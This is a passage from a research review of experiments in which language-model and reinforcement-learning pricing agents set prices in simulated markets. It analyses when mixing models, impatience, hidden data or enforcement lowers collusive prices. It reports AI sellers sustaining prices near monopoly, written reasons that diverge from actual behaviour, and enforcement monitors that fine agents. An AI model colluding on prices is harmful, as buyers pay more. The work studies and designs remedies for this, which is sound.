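| No-regret learner with a seller that draws prices at fixed odds | Neither seller uses threats | Well above the competitive price |

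The last pair, from Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, shows that responsiveness is not the only route to high prices. The random seller does not look for its own best price, whereas all four of Bichler and colleagues' bandits do. Aaron Roth, who worked on the fixed-odds result, told Quanta Magazine in *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) that it is "hard to figure out what to rule out." A rule that allowed only algorithms incapable of threats would permit this pair.

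Q-learners fall in between. They can learn to respond to a rival's prices, but only slowly and with one partner. A faster learner can discover that undercutting is profitable long before a Q-learner learns to punish it. This would explain why Q-learners collude with each other and lose to almost everything else. Buyers don't always benefit when one algorithm exploits another. The attacker that Rocher and colleagues built took most of the profit while prices stayed high.

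The two sets of results also imply opposite things about which algorithms firms will choose. In Abada and colleagues' simulations, a firm that wants to earn more has a reason to abandon the algorithm that colludes. In Bhole and Surana's tournament, the algorithms that earned the most have the traits that sustain high prices, so firms could end up colluding if each picked the best performer. Both conclusions depend on which algorithms compete. A strategy that rewards cooperation does well when enough of its opponents cooperate in return, and it would do much worse against bandit algorithms that cannot observe its prices. Bhole and Surana's tournament seems the closer model of online markets, where rivals' prices are public and a rule for matching them takes a few lines of code.

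## Experiments that change one feature of a language-model seller

Language models make it easy to vary one feature of a seller while keeping everything else about the two sellers the same. An experimenter can make a seller impatient by changing a number in its prompt, or hide its rival's prices by leaving them out of its history. Keppo and colleagues did both in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* to test their threshold theory, then varied model size, the type of algorithm and the number of sellers. They conclude that most differences between sellers make collusion fragile. Prices were lower in most of their mixed pairs than in the more collusive uniform pair, but that comparison alone can't show that the difference between the sellers was the reason.

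### Ten runs of each pairing

Most of the sellers ran on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a freely available model with about 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made it by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on step-by-step reasoning generated by R1, DeepSeek's much larger model.

The sellers compete in the market that Calvano and colleagues used, where the Nash price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. The prompt is similar to Fish and colleagues' but adds a discount factor. The discount factor is 0.95 for patient sellers and zero for myopic sellers, for whom only the current round should matter.

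Each pairing ran ten times for up to 1,000 rounds. A run stopped early once all prices had stayed within 5 percent of the lowest one for 100 rounds in a row. Keppo and colleagues call this sustained collusion, but the rule requires only that prices be close together, so two myopic sellers charging the Nash price also meet it. Because the run then ends, the results also don't show how long the high prices would have lasted.

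| Pair | Average rounds until the run stopped | Price | Rise over the Nash price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 195 | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two myopic sellers | 159 | 1.47 | 0% |
| Patient and myopic | 141 | 1.62 | 10% |
| One sees the rival's past prices, one does not | 151 | 1.58 | 7% |
| 32B model and 14B model | 458 | 1.78 | 21% |
| Language model and frozen Q-learner | Never stopped early | 1.51 | 2% |
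| Language model and Q-learner that keeps learning | Never stopped early | 1.58 | 8% |

The prices in the last two rows are lower partly because, for pairs that did not meet the rule, Keppo and colleagues reported the lower of the two prices in round 1,000 instead of the average price.

### Impatience explains almost all of the fall

Replacing one patient seller with a myopic one lowered the price from 1.80 to 1.62, far more than chance would explain. Keppo and colleagues do not calculate a mixing effect, but we can do so from their prices because they also tested a pair of myopic sellers. The two uniform pairs average 1.64, so the mixing effect is about −0.02. Roughly nine-tenths of the fall comes from having a less patient seller rather than from mixing.

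Even the remaining two cents may be noise. With ten runs per pairing, the mixing effect has a standard error of about 0.009, so it is borderline statistically significant. The effect also changes sign, to +0.04, when we measure it in profits instead of prices. If both sellers charge their pair's average price, the collusion index is about 0.91 for the patient pair, zero for the myopic pair and 0.49 for the mixed pair. Profit rises quickly just above the Nash price and slowly near the monopoly price, so a pair whose price is halfway between the two earns more than half of the extra profit from collusion.

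Keppo and colleagues repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs per pairing. Two patient sellers charged 2.31, two myopic sellers charged 1.05, and the mixed pair charged 2.00. The uniform pairs average 1.68, so the mixing effect is +0.32. The researchers still count this as support for their main result because the mixed pair charged less than the two patient sellers.

The mixed pair was also much more profitable for the sellers than the patient pair. At the patient pair's price of 2.31, about 64 percent of buyers buy nothing, and the collusion index is only 0.14. At the mixed pair's price of 2.00, the index is about 0.96, so the sellers earn almost the full monopoly profit. Buyers were also a little better off than with two patient sellers.

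### Why a myopic partner does not end collusion

The threshold theory predicts the Nash price when one seller is fully myopic. The experiment found prices 10 percent above the Nash level with DeepSeek's model and 36 percent above it with GPT-5-mini. Keppo and colleagues say the results agree with the theory in direction. The DeepSeek prices do, but something other than a threat must be keeping them above the Nash level.

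One possible explanation is price leadership of the kind Brown and MacKay describe. If the myopic seller always charges its best reply to the patient seller's price, the patient seller earns the most in this market by charging about 1.64, to which the best reply is about 1.55. Both sellers then earn more than at the Nash price. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient seller charged 1.65, very close to this prediction. The myopic seller charged 1.60, which was 5 cents above its best reply but reduced its profit by only about 1 percent.

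The same explanation doesn't fit GPT-5-mini. The stopping rule keeps the two prices within 5 percent of each other, so the myopic seller must have charged at least 1.95, although its best reply was about 1.70. A simpler habit of charging slightly less than the rival would explain more. Two sellers with that habit would push each other's prices down toward cost, where the myopic GPT-5-mini pairs ended up. If only one seller had the habit, it would stay just below a patient partner that held its price. The myopic DeepSeek seller wrote in round 4 that it would consider pricing slightly below its opponent, but nobody has tested whether this habit causes the observed prices.

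This kind of leadership should fail when sellers choose quantities, because a seller that cuts its output gives its rival a reason to produce more. The results in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) fit this prediction. GPT-4 ended near the Nash outcome against a rival that always played its best response, while five GPT-4 sellers together kept the price above the Nash level.

It is also unclear how far a discount factor in a prompt makes a model impatient. The label "myopic" describes the prompt, and models respond to it differently. When Fish and colleagues added a statement that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. The sellers' plans became 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars, perhaps because the new sentence drew attention to the future. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) told sellers running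 on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, that only the current round counted. Their price index rose from 1.86 to 2.16, although impatience should lower prices.

### Pairings without a full baseline

For the other mixed pairs, we have only one of the two uniform pairs needed to calculate the mixing effect. We can still work out what price the missing pair would have to charge for the effect to be zero. Mixing lowers prices relative to the average of the two uniform pairs if the missing pair would charge more than that, and raises them if it would charge less.

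| Mixed pair | Missing pair | Price at which the mixing effect is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal access to price data | Neither sees the rival's prices | 1.35 |
| 32B and 14B models | Two 14B models | 1.75 |
| Language model and frozen Q-learner | Two frozen Q-learners | 1.21 |
| Language model and learning Q-learner | Two learning Q-learners | 1.37 |

The experiment with unequal data gives the study's best evidence for a negative mixing effect. The effect is negative unless two sellers without price data would charge less than 1.35, and none of the DeepSeek groups priced that low.

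Keppo and colleagues explain the fall through monitoring. In their example run, the seller without data chose 1.60 early and stayed there. The informed seller tried a higher price in round 7, got no response, and later settled on 1.55. This fits the theory's prediction that a badly informed seller tempts its rival to undercut. The informed seller's final price was also close to 1.53, the best reply to 1.60.

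However, the low price may come entirely from the seller without data. If two sellers without data would also settle at 1.58, pairing one with an informed seller makes no difference. They might instead charge much more, since sellers that ignore their rivals can each drift toward a monopoly price, as in the simulations by Hansen, Misra and Pai.

The informed seller gains little from its advantage. At prices of 1.55 and 1.60, it earns about 0.28 per round and its rival 0.25, while two fully informed sellers earn about 0.33 each, so both would earn more if the informed seller shared its data. This supports Keppo and colleagues' concern about data sharing, which they connect to the US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage over the use of competitors' nonpublic data in pricing software. But the experiment hides prices that rivals in many markets can look up, so it only roughly indicates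 what a ban on sharing confidential data would do.

With GPT-5-mini sellers, unequal data lowered the price from 2.31 to 2.09, but this brought it closer to the monopoly price and raised profits. The mixing effect on price would be negative only if two sellers without data charged more than 1.86.

**A larger and a smaller model.** The 32B and 14B models reached almost the same price as two 32B models but took more than twice as long to settle. Keppo and colleagues describe the larger model as a leader that anchors the price and the smaller one as a follower. Their evidence comes from one run with three phases:

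1. For the first 344 rounds, the 32B seller charged 1.82 on average and changed its price 48 times. The 14B seller charged 1.89 and changed its price 83 times.
2. From about round 249, the 14B seller kept to a narrow band between 1.80 and 1.85.
3. The 32B seller then moved down to about 1.75, just below its rival, and the 14B seller settled near 1.80.

The 14B model made more price changes and ended up near the 32B model's price, but it charged more throughout, and the 32B model undercut it. If the price leader is the seller whose high price the other settles near, the 14B model fits that description at least as well as the 32B model. At the final prices, the 32B seller earns about 0.34 per round and the 14B seller 0.30. Lee found a similar pattern among models from different vendors, where the model that raised the price earned the least.

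The long delay did not help buyers in this run either, because prices were higher before the sellers settled than afterward.

Whether the size difference stabilizes collusion depends on what two 14B sellers would charge. If they would charge the competitive price of 1.47, the mixing effect is about +0.14, and the larger model is raising the price. If they would charge 1.80, leadership by the larger model isn't needed to explain the price. The closest evidence is in *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026), which tested uniform pairs of the Qwen-2.5 models underlying the two DeepSeek models. Both earned less than the Nash profit, with a collusion index of −0.30 for the 14B model and −1.13 for the 32B model. The reasoning training, the prompt or both evidently changed the 32B model's behavior a great deal, so these results are a poor guide to how two 14B DeepSeek sellers would price.

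**A language model and a Q-learner.** Keppo and colleagues first trained Q-learners in pairs, then matched one with a language model. In one version they froze the Q-learner's table, and in the other the Q-learner kept learning. Neither pair settled. Keppo and colleagues argue that the language model held its price steady to signal cooperation, but the Q-learner could not interpret the signal.

The frozen Q-learners that Eschenbaum and colleagues trained lost almost all their collusion when they met new rivals, even though those rivals were also Q-learners. The drop here may have the same cause, in which case a second Q-learner from another training run would have lowered the price just as well.

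These Q-learners may also have learned very little. Keppo and colleagues give the exploration rate as e^(−0.004t), which fades a thousand times as fast as in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment. At that speed, a learner makes only about 250 random moves in total, too few to try most prices in most situations even once. Keppo and colleagues don't report what price a pair of trained Q-learners reached, so it is unclear whether the Q-learner paired with the language model could collude at all.

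### Three sellers colluded more than two

Keppo and colleagues also tested groups of three, four and five patient sellers. They report prices 36, 11 and 3 percent above the competitive level, but for all three groups they define that level as the Nash price for two sellers, which is too high for larger groups. The table uses the correct benchmarks for each group size.

| Sellers | Average rounds until the run stopped | Price | Nash price | Monopoly price | Price index | Rise over the group's own Nash price |
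|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 0.73 | 22% |
| 3 | 208 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 542 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.42 | 23% |
| 5 | Never stopped early | 1.51 (lowest price) | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.26 | 15% |

Three sellers reached the exact monopoly price, and four still priced about as far above their Nash price, in percentage terms, as two did. The results show collusion weakening as the group grows only from three sellers upward. Keppo and colleagues attribute the weakening to growing uncertainty about rivals. The sellers' written reasons are about matching the others' prices in groups of three, testing prices in groups of four, and the danger of being undercut in groups of five.

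The three-seller result may depend on a round number, because the monopoly price for three sellers in this market is 2.00, exactly twice the cost. Small language models trained by Tran and Yu also settled on twice the cost, although this was above the monopoly price in their two-seller market. When Lee and Park increased the number of sellers from two to three, Claude Sonnet 4.5's collusion index fell from 0.98 to 0.36 and GPT-5's fell from 0.56 to 0.27. The peak at three sellers is therefore unlikely to be a general feature of language models.

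### What sellers write about price wars

Keppo and colleagues rely heavily on the models' written reasons to explain why each pairing behaved as it did, though they acknowledge that this text does not reveal a model's internal computation. They call the 32B model a leader partly because avoiding price wars came up 97 times in its written reasons during the first 344 rounds of the example run.

Tran and Yu tested directly whether sellers that write about price wars also wage them. For the forced-cut test, they copied a running market, cut one seller's price by 10 percent in the copy, and compared the rival's next price in the two markets. Both markets used the same random numbers, so the cut was essentially the only difference between them. A seller that maximizes only its current profit would lower its price by about 0.3 to 0.4 cents for each cent its rival cut, so only a larger response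 counts as punishment.

The open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16 percent of their responses, but did not retaliate. GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46 percent and did retaliate, by matching the price cut in full. Even so, it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Most of the other models appeared to follow fixed rules. For example, multiplying all prices and costs by ten, which should make no real difference, changed the price index in six of the seven open-model set-ups.

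Lee and Park found a different kind of mismatch, between sellers' written reasons and how they responded to rivals' prices. In one three-seller run, the Claude Sonnet 4.5 sellers all wrote about both rivals' prices, but in the price records, one seller's past prices helped predict another's for only one of the six ordered pairs of sellers. GPT-5's written reasons matched its price records much better, but it still priced above the Nash level, so accurate reasons don't show that a seller is competing.

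A fixed rule might also explain part of Keppo and colleagues' benchmark. When they ran their DeepSeek model as the only seller, it settled at a price of 1.82. The best price for a lone seller is 1.80, which is also where two patient sellers ended up. That match may be a coincidence, since the model priced much lower in the myopic pairs. But if each patient seller was charging what it would charge alone, there was no agreement to break up by hiding a rival's prices or adding a Q-learner. Forced price cuts would help settle this, but Keppo and colleagues did not use them.

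### Diversity as a policy

Keppo and colleagues propose that regulators encourage competing firms to use different kinds of algorithm, to make coordination harder. The proposal has some merit, because if two patient sellers would otherwise charge 1.80, replacing one of them with a myopic seller or a Q-learner lowers the price, and buyers gain whatever the reason for the fall.

A policy that promotes differences between sellers would also apply where those differences raise prices. Two myopic DeepSeek sellers charge 1.47, and making one of them patient raises the price to 1.62. With GPT-5-mini, the same change nearly doubles the price, from 1.05 to 2.00. Pairing a 14B model with a 32B model also adds diversity but barely benefits buyers. The effect in these experiments depends on which seller joins the market, so a regulator would have to know how that seller prices before recommending it.

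Differences in how firms deploy a language model can also keep prices up. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical products, where competition should push prices close to cost. One seller set a price every round after seeing the full price history. The other chose probabilities for a range of prices from a summary of its own profits, without seeing its rival's price. The first kept its price high, and the second learned to charge slightly less. Occasionally the first briefly cut its price to win sales, then raised it again. Both prices could stay above cost. When two sellers both used a similar summary-based method, updating every 25 rounds, their prices moved toward the competitive level.

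Personalized pricing may provide a better argument for diversity. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) models firms that set a separate price for each customer. Firms that train on similar data or start from the same model make correlated predictions, and consumers are worse off as the correlation rises. This argument concerns similarity itself, so it avoids the confusion with impatience. Keppo and colleagues' experiments cannot test it because their sellers charge every customer the same price.

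In Keppo and colleagues' GPT-5-mini runs, a prompt against collusion lowered prices far more than any difference between sellers did. Prices fell to between 1.03 and 1.05 for patient, myopic and mixed pairs, and to 1.44 for the pair with unequal data. Firms are unlikely to adopt such a prompt voluntarily, because at a price of 1.04 each seller earns about a tenth of its Nash profit. Keppo and colleagues also doubt that regulators could check which prompts firms use.

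## Experiments that mix language models from different vendors

Sellers that run on different vendors' models differ in many ways at once. Developers use different training data and methods, so one model may open with a higher price than another, respond faster to a price cut, or stop experimenting sooner. An experiment that mixes vendors cannot isolate the effect of any one difference, but it most closely matches the practical case where competing shops buy their pricing tools from different companies.

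Lee tested mixing models from different vendors in September 2026, using the four-seller market, where the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The sellers ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. Each was its vendor's cheapest model, set to the lowest level of reasoning available. Lee shortened Fish and colleagues' profit prompt for the experiment. Each round, a seller saw all prices from the last 20 rounds, its own sales and profits, and two short notes it had written the round before.

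Lee tested eleven market compositions: four uniform, six with two sellers from each of two vendors, and one with a seller from every vendor. Lee ran each composition 20 times for 200 rounds and measured outcomes over the last 50 rounds.

### How each model prices against itself

| Model used by all four sellers | Mean collusion index | Median index | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
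| Claude | 0.79 | 0.85 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.87 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.13 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT | −0.15 | −0.34 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |

Claude and Gemini markets were each more profitable than DeepSeek and GPT markets, and all four differences remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The difference between Claude and Gemini could easily be due to chance.

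GPT has the lowest index and the highest price. In 14 of its 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, where most buyers buy nothing, and in two runs they fell below cost. The GPT sellers' notes contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near their rivals' prices.

Gemini had a milder version of the same problem. Four of its runs are described as stuck at 3.00, and Lee classes them as overpriced, meaning more than 0.30 above the monopoly price. But Lee also reports that 18 of the 20 Gemini runs earned well above the Nash profit, which is impossible at 3.00, so at most two can have stayed there.

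### Mixing lowered prices more than profits

The table shows how mixing affects the collusion index, which Lee reports, and the average price, which we can calculate from Lee's figures.

| Mixed market | Collusion index | Mixing effect on index | Average price | Mixing effect on price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | +0.25 | 1.82 | −0.08 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | +0.16 | 2.08 | −0.02 |
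| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | +0.06 | 2.06 | −0.39 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | −0.15 | 1.55 | −0.51 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | −0.19 | 1.56 | −0.15 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | −0.36 | 1.55 | −0.72 |
| All four | 0.02 | −0.38 | 1.41 | −0.67 |

Across all compositions, the collusion index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, but the difference was not significant. Lee concludes that mixing alone does not reduce collusion, and that markets containing Gemini become more collusive when mixed.

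Mixing lowered the price in all seven mixed markets. Prices averaged 1.72 in mixed markets and 2.08 in uniform ones, a difference equal to half the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices. The price results differ from the profit results because the overpriced runs in the uniform GPT and Gemini markets raise the price baseline and lower the profit baseline. When Gemini was mixed with Claude, only one run in 20 was overpriced, and the average price was almost exactly the monopoly price. This mix helped sellers a great deal but made almost no difference to buyers.

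The evidence for any single mixed market is weak. Lee's main test shuffles the labels of mixed and uniform runs to see how often chance alone would produce an effect as large. The p-values are 0.017 for the four-model market, 0.035 for Gemini with Claude and 0.049 for Gemini with DeepSeek, but none is significant after correction for seven tests. On a second test, which compares the runs' ranks, Lee reports that only the four-model result remains significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.049. However, Gemini with Claude has a smaller uncorrected p-value on that test (0.003 against 0.007), so it should remain significant too.

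Lee collected the runs in two batches on consecutive days. The four-model effect was nearly the same in both (−0.39 and −0.37), but the effect for Gemini with GPT changed from −0.30 to +0.43, so its average is not informative.

A weak member cannot explain every fall in price. The market mixing Claude and GPT averaged a price of 1.55, well below both uniform markets, as the focal-point account predicts when unlike sellers fail to coordinate. The four-model market averaged 1.41, below all four uniform markets, though only 0.10 below DeepSeek's. The simpler explanation of a weak member fits the market mixing Claude and DeepSeek, where the price of 1.56 is close to what four DeepSeek sellers charge.

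### Opening prices, early cuts and late inertia

Lee attributes the results to how each model starts, how it reacts in the first 30 rounds, and how it behaves afterward. An undercut here means a rival has newly cut its price to at least one cent below the seller's.

| | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening price | 3.00 every time | 2.50 every time | 2.74 on average | 1.87 on average |
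| Rounds with a price change, rounds 2 to 30 | 50% | 27% | 77% | 40% |
| Rounds with a price change, after round 30 | 8% | 3% | 27% | 23% |
| Cuts its price after an undercut, rounds 2 to 30 | 51% | 54% | 63% | 23% |
| Cuts its price after an undercut, after round 30 | 22% | 18% | 31% | 30% |

Prices start high in markets that include Gemini. They fall quickly while the sellers respond to each other's cuts, until Gemini and Claude almost stop changing their prices. The market price tends to stay near that level. According to Lee, Gemini raises the final price because it starts highest and stops cutting at the highest price, while Claude follows more aggressive rivals to lower prices before it stops.

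The opening price explains less of this than Lee suggests. DeepSeek opens above Claude but settles at the lowest price of the four models in its uniform markets, and GPT opens lowest but ends highest. How far a model lowers its price seems to matter more than its opening price. An experiment that assigned opening prices could separate the two effects, but Lee let each model choose its own.

The sellers' inertia late in a run is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the threat of a price war keeps prices high. Undercutting the monopoly price is very profitable, and after round 30 rivals rarely respond to a new undercut in the next round. Prices may stay high mostly because the sellers have stopped looking for more profitable ones. Lee did not force any seller to cut its price, so we don't know how the models would have responded to a large cut. Many of the recorded undercuts were probably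 tiny. Late in a run, Gemini lowered its price in the round after an undercut only 22 percent of the time, yet its price was within two cents of the undercutting rival's 48 percent of the time.

### The price leader earns less than its followers

When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. A seller whose price is six cents lower sells 27 percent more at a margin only 7 percent smaller, so each DeepSeek seller earned more than each Gemini seller. The collusion index was 0.87 for the DeepSeek sellers and 0.59 for the Gemini sellers. In markets with only DeepSeek sellers, the index was just 0.24, so DeepSeek gained far more from Gemini's high prices than Gemini did.

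At these average prices, a single Gemini seller could have closed the gap by matching DeepSeek's price, which would have raised its profit for the round by about 12 percent. Gemini usually did not change its price, so its followers kept their advantage. D'Aspremont and colleagues' model of price leadership predicts this division of profit, though nothing suggests that Gemini meant to lead.

In all six two-vendor markets, the model with the lower average price earned more. DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. The difference between Claude and Gemini is small. They earned the same in 14 of 20 runs, and Claude earned more in the other six. Lee says the same order holds in the four-model market, but Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek there.

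This arrangement may not last. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler and colleagues paired a language model that kept its price high with a learning algorithm that could work out what every possible price would have earned. The algorithm kept its price one or two steps below the language model's and took 71 percent of the profit over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds, the language model abandoned its high price and both prices fell sharply. Lee's mixed markets ended at round 200, which may be too early to see a model abandon a high price.

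### Why markets with two GPT sellers never settle

Lee counts a run as settled if at most five of its last 50 rounds include a price change of more than half a cent by any seller. Only 11 of the 100 runs with a GPT seller settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without one. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep most runs from settling. When they were paired with Gemini, 1 of 20 runs settled, compared with 2 of 20 with DeepSeek and 3 of 20 with Claude.

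In Lee's account, GPT sellers move a little toward their rivals' prices each round, the rivals treat the movement as a signal and respond, and the exchange never ends. The number of settled runs is weak evidence that the rivals respond, because GPT's own price changes also affect that number. If two GPT sellers each move independently in 23 percent of rounds, at least one of them moves in about 20 of the last 50 rounds. The three pairings with GPT averaged between 16 and 27 such rounds, which could have happened without any reaction from the rivals.

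GPT's constant price changes hurt its own profits. It charged only two cents more than Gemini on average, which is too small a gap to explain why it earned so much less. Lee attributes the rest of the difference to timing, because GPT's price tends to be above its partner's just after the partner cuts its price and below it just after the partner raises it.

### Separating competition from disorder

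Low profits can mean that sellers compete, or that they set prices so badly that nobody benefits. To tell these apart, Lee calculated indices for consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, and total surplus, the combined gain of buyers and sellers. Each index is 1 at the Nash price and 0 at the monopoly price.

| Market | Consumer surplus index | Total profit of the four sellers | Total surplus index |
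|---|---|---|---|
| Nash price | 1 | 0.326 | 1 |
| All four models | 0.94 | 0.335 | 0.82 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 0.91 | 0.275 | 0.41 |
| Claude and GPT | 0.85 | 0.309 | 0.35 |
| Uniform DeepSeek | 0.76 | 0.439 | 0.75 |
| Uniform Claude | 0.21 | 0.706 | 0.22 |
| Monopoly price | 0 | 0.804 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | −0.01 | 0.764 | −0.26 |
| Uniform GPT | −0.11 | 0.255 | −3.42 |
| Uniform Gemini | −0.19 | 0.673 | −1.42 |

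On average, the four-model market comes closest to competition on every measure in the table, but its 20 runs varied widely. Ten ended near the Nash outcome, seven were partly collusive, and three were close to monopoly. Only five of the 20 runs settled.

In the two markets that pair GPT with Claude or DeepSeek, buyers do almost as well as they would under competition, but sellers earn less than the Nash profit even though prices average well above the Nash price. In some runs sellers lose buyers by charging too much, and in others they sell below cost. Sellers could not stay in business for long this way, so the low prices are unlikely to last. Markets with only GPT sellers have the worst results. Buyers are worse off than under a cartel, and sellers are worse off than under competition. Together, buyers and sellers in those markets get only about 40 percent of the value they would get at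 the Nash price.

Mixing raised the consumer surplus index by about 0.77 in the four-model market, 0.80 for Claude with GPT, and 0.59 for GPT with DeepSeek. Lee does not test these effects, but judging by the confidence intervals for each market, all three are too large to be due to chance. Mixing Gemini with Claude or DeepSeek changed the index by less than 0.04.

Most of the gain to buyers therefore comes from markets with a GPT seller. Lee's design cannot separate the benefit of variety from the effect of GPT, because the only market with more than two vendors includes GPT. A market that combined Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek would have helped separate the two.

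### A quantity-setting game with three vendors

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, found even less sign that mixing vendors disrupts coordination. Their sellers chose how much of two products to make, and the market set the prices. The sellers were OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, xAI's Grok-4 Fast and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested in three same-model pairs and three cross-vendor pairs, with 15 runs of each pair.

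Collusion in this game usually means that sellers divide the market, each specializing in one product. The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how much more specialized the sellers were and how much more concentrated the markets were than under competition.

| Pair | Average score |
|---|---|
| Two Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 |
| Two GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 |
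| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 |

Cross-vendor pairs averaged 3.22 and same-model pairs averaged 2.98. The mixing effect of +0.24 is about the size that chance would produce with this many runs. The only large effect, about +0.7 for GPT-5 Mini with Gemini, is in the direction of more collusion.

The game's design may explain why different models coordinated so easily. It is modeled on an earlier experiment in which each seller could make a different product more cheaply. By concentrating on their cheaper products, the sellers divide the market without having to predict each other's behavior. They can use the cost difference as a cue, much as players used differences in patience in Agranov and colleagues' laboratory games. Four sellers with identical costs and products have no such cue. Specialization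 also saves money here, so a high score does not necessarily mean that buyers pay more.

### Warnings, penalties and new sellers

Mixing vendors is only one way to make language-model sellers compete. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tested a ban in the prompt and a system of external enforcement. Garra (*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, 2026) tested three remedies on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers in the standard two-seller market, running each remedy seven times. Garra's index is based on prices, so the table also uses the price index for Lee's four-model market, with the average of the four uniform markets as that market's starting point.

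| Remedy | Study | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seller from each of four vendors | Lee | Price index | 1.04 | 0.11 |
| Warning in the prompt | Garra | Price index | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Penalty that grows with overcharging | Garra | Price index | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Third seller with random prices | Garra | Price index | 0.57 | −0.37 |
| Ban in the prompt | Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Score from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 |
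| External enforcement | Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Score from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 1.82 |

Warning or instructing a model has widely varying results. Garra's warning about a regulator and possible penalties removed more than half of the overcharge. The ban that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues wrote had almost no effect on average. It lowered the score of Grok pairs from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised that of GPT-5 Mini pairs from 2.93 to 3.60. Yet when Keppo and colleagues gave GPT-5 Mini a prompt against collusion, its prices fell far below the Nash price. The difference is probably because a seller in a pricing game can comply by charging less, whereas a seller in the quantity game has to recognize that making its cheaper product counts as dividing the market.

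Garra's penalty reduces the profit that a seller sees after each round. The chance of detection rises when the average price has stayed above the Nash level for 25 rounds, and the damages build up with each seller's overcharge. The sellers never see the formula, only the lower profits from high prices, and a search of their notes found no clear sign that they had detected a regulator. However, the regulator has to know the Nash and monopoly prices, which is realistic only in a simulation.

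In the quantity game, an external enforcement program watches for specialization and synchronized changes. It first warns a seller, then fines it 35, 75 or 100 percent of its profit for the round, and can finally suspend it. Across 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Severe collusion fell from 50 percent of runs to 5.6 percent. Some of this improvement may be superficial, because the program punishes the same specialization that the score measures and sends sellers notices to diversify. The sellers' total profit fell by 16 percent, partly because of the fines.

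This experiment also allows a direct comparison between mixing and enforcement. Enforcement lowered the average score from 2.98 to 1.84 in same-model pairs and from 3.22 to 1.80 in cross-vendor pairs. Mixing vendors did not lower the average score by itself, and it made little difference to how well enforcement worked.

**A new seller.** Garra's third seller picks a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 each round, close to the two-seller Nash price of 1.47. The two DeepSeek sellers averaged 1.73 before it entered and 1.33 afterward. Ordinary competition accounts for roughly 60 percent of that fall. With the new seller present, the other two have a Nash price of 1.39 and a best joint price of 1.56, so their price would have dropped to about 1.49 even if they had colluded to the same degree as before.

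The random seller in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' example raised prices instead, because it drew its prices from the whole range up to the monopoly price, while Garra's stays near the competitive price. A seller that does not react to its competitors can push market prices up or down, depending on what it charges. Adding one is also harder to carry out than a warning, because somebody has to supply real goods at those prices.

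### What low-cost models reveal about stronger ones

Lee describes the tendency to collude as a property of the model. The nine models that Lee and Park tested in uniform two-seller markets differed widely, with collusion indices ranging from 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to −2.20 for Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. In that market, the index can fall below about −1.95 only if sellers lose money, so the Llama sellers must have priced below cost at least some of the time. All three proprietary models scored higher than all six open ones.

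But the same model can also behave differently in another experiment. Lee's Claude sellers used Claude Haiku 4.5 and scored 0.79 in a group of four. In Lee and Park's experiments, the same model scored only 0.37 with two sellers and 0.19 with three, although smaller groups should find it easier to collude. Lee and Park's sellers saw only the previous round's prices and their own cumulative profit, and half of the runs used a prompt that mentioned the benefits of cutting prices.

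Bichler and colleagues found that what a seller can see affects prices more than whether it outputs a single price or a set of probabilities. Prices fell the most when the rival's price was hidden and the full price history was replaced with a summary. These changes also reduced the share of sellers' notes that discussed the rival from between 96 and 99 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. Two shops that use the same vendor's model could therefore still form a mixed pair if they see different information, and shops that use different vendors' models could behave alike.

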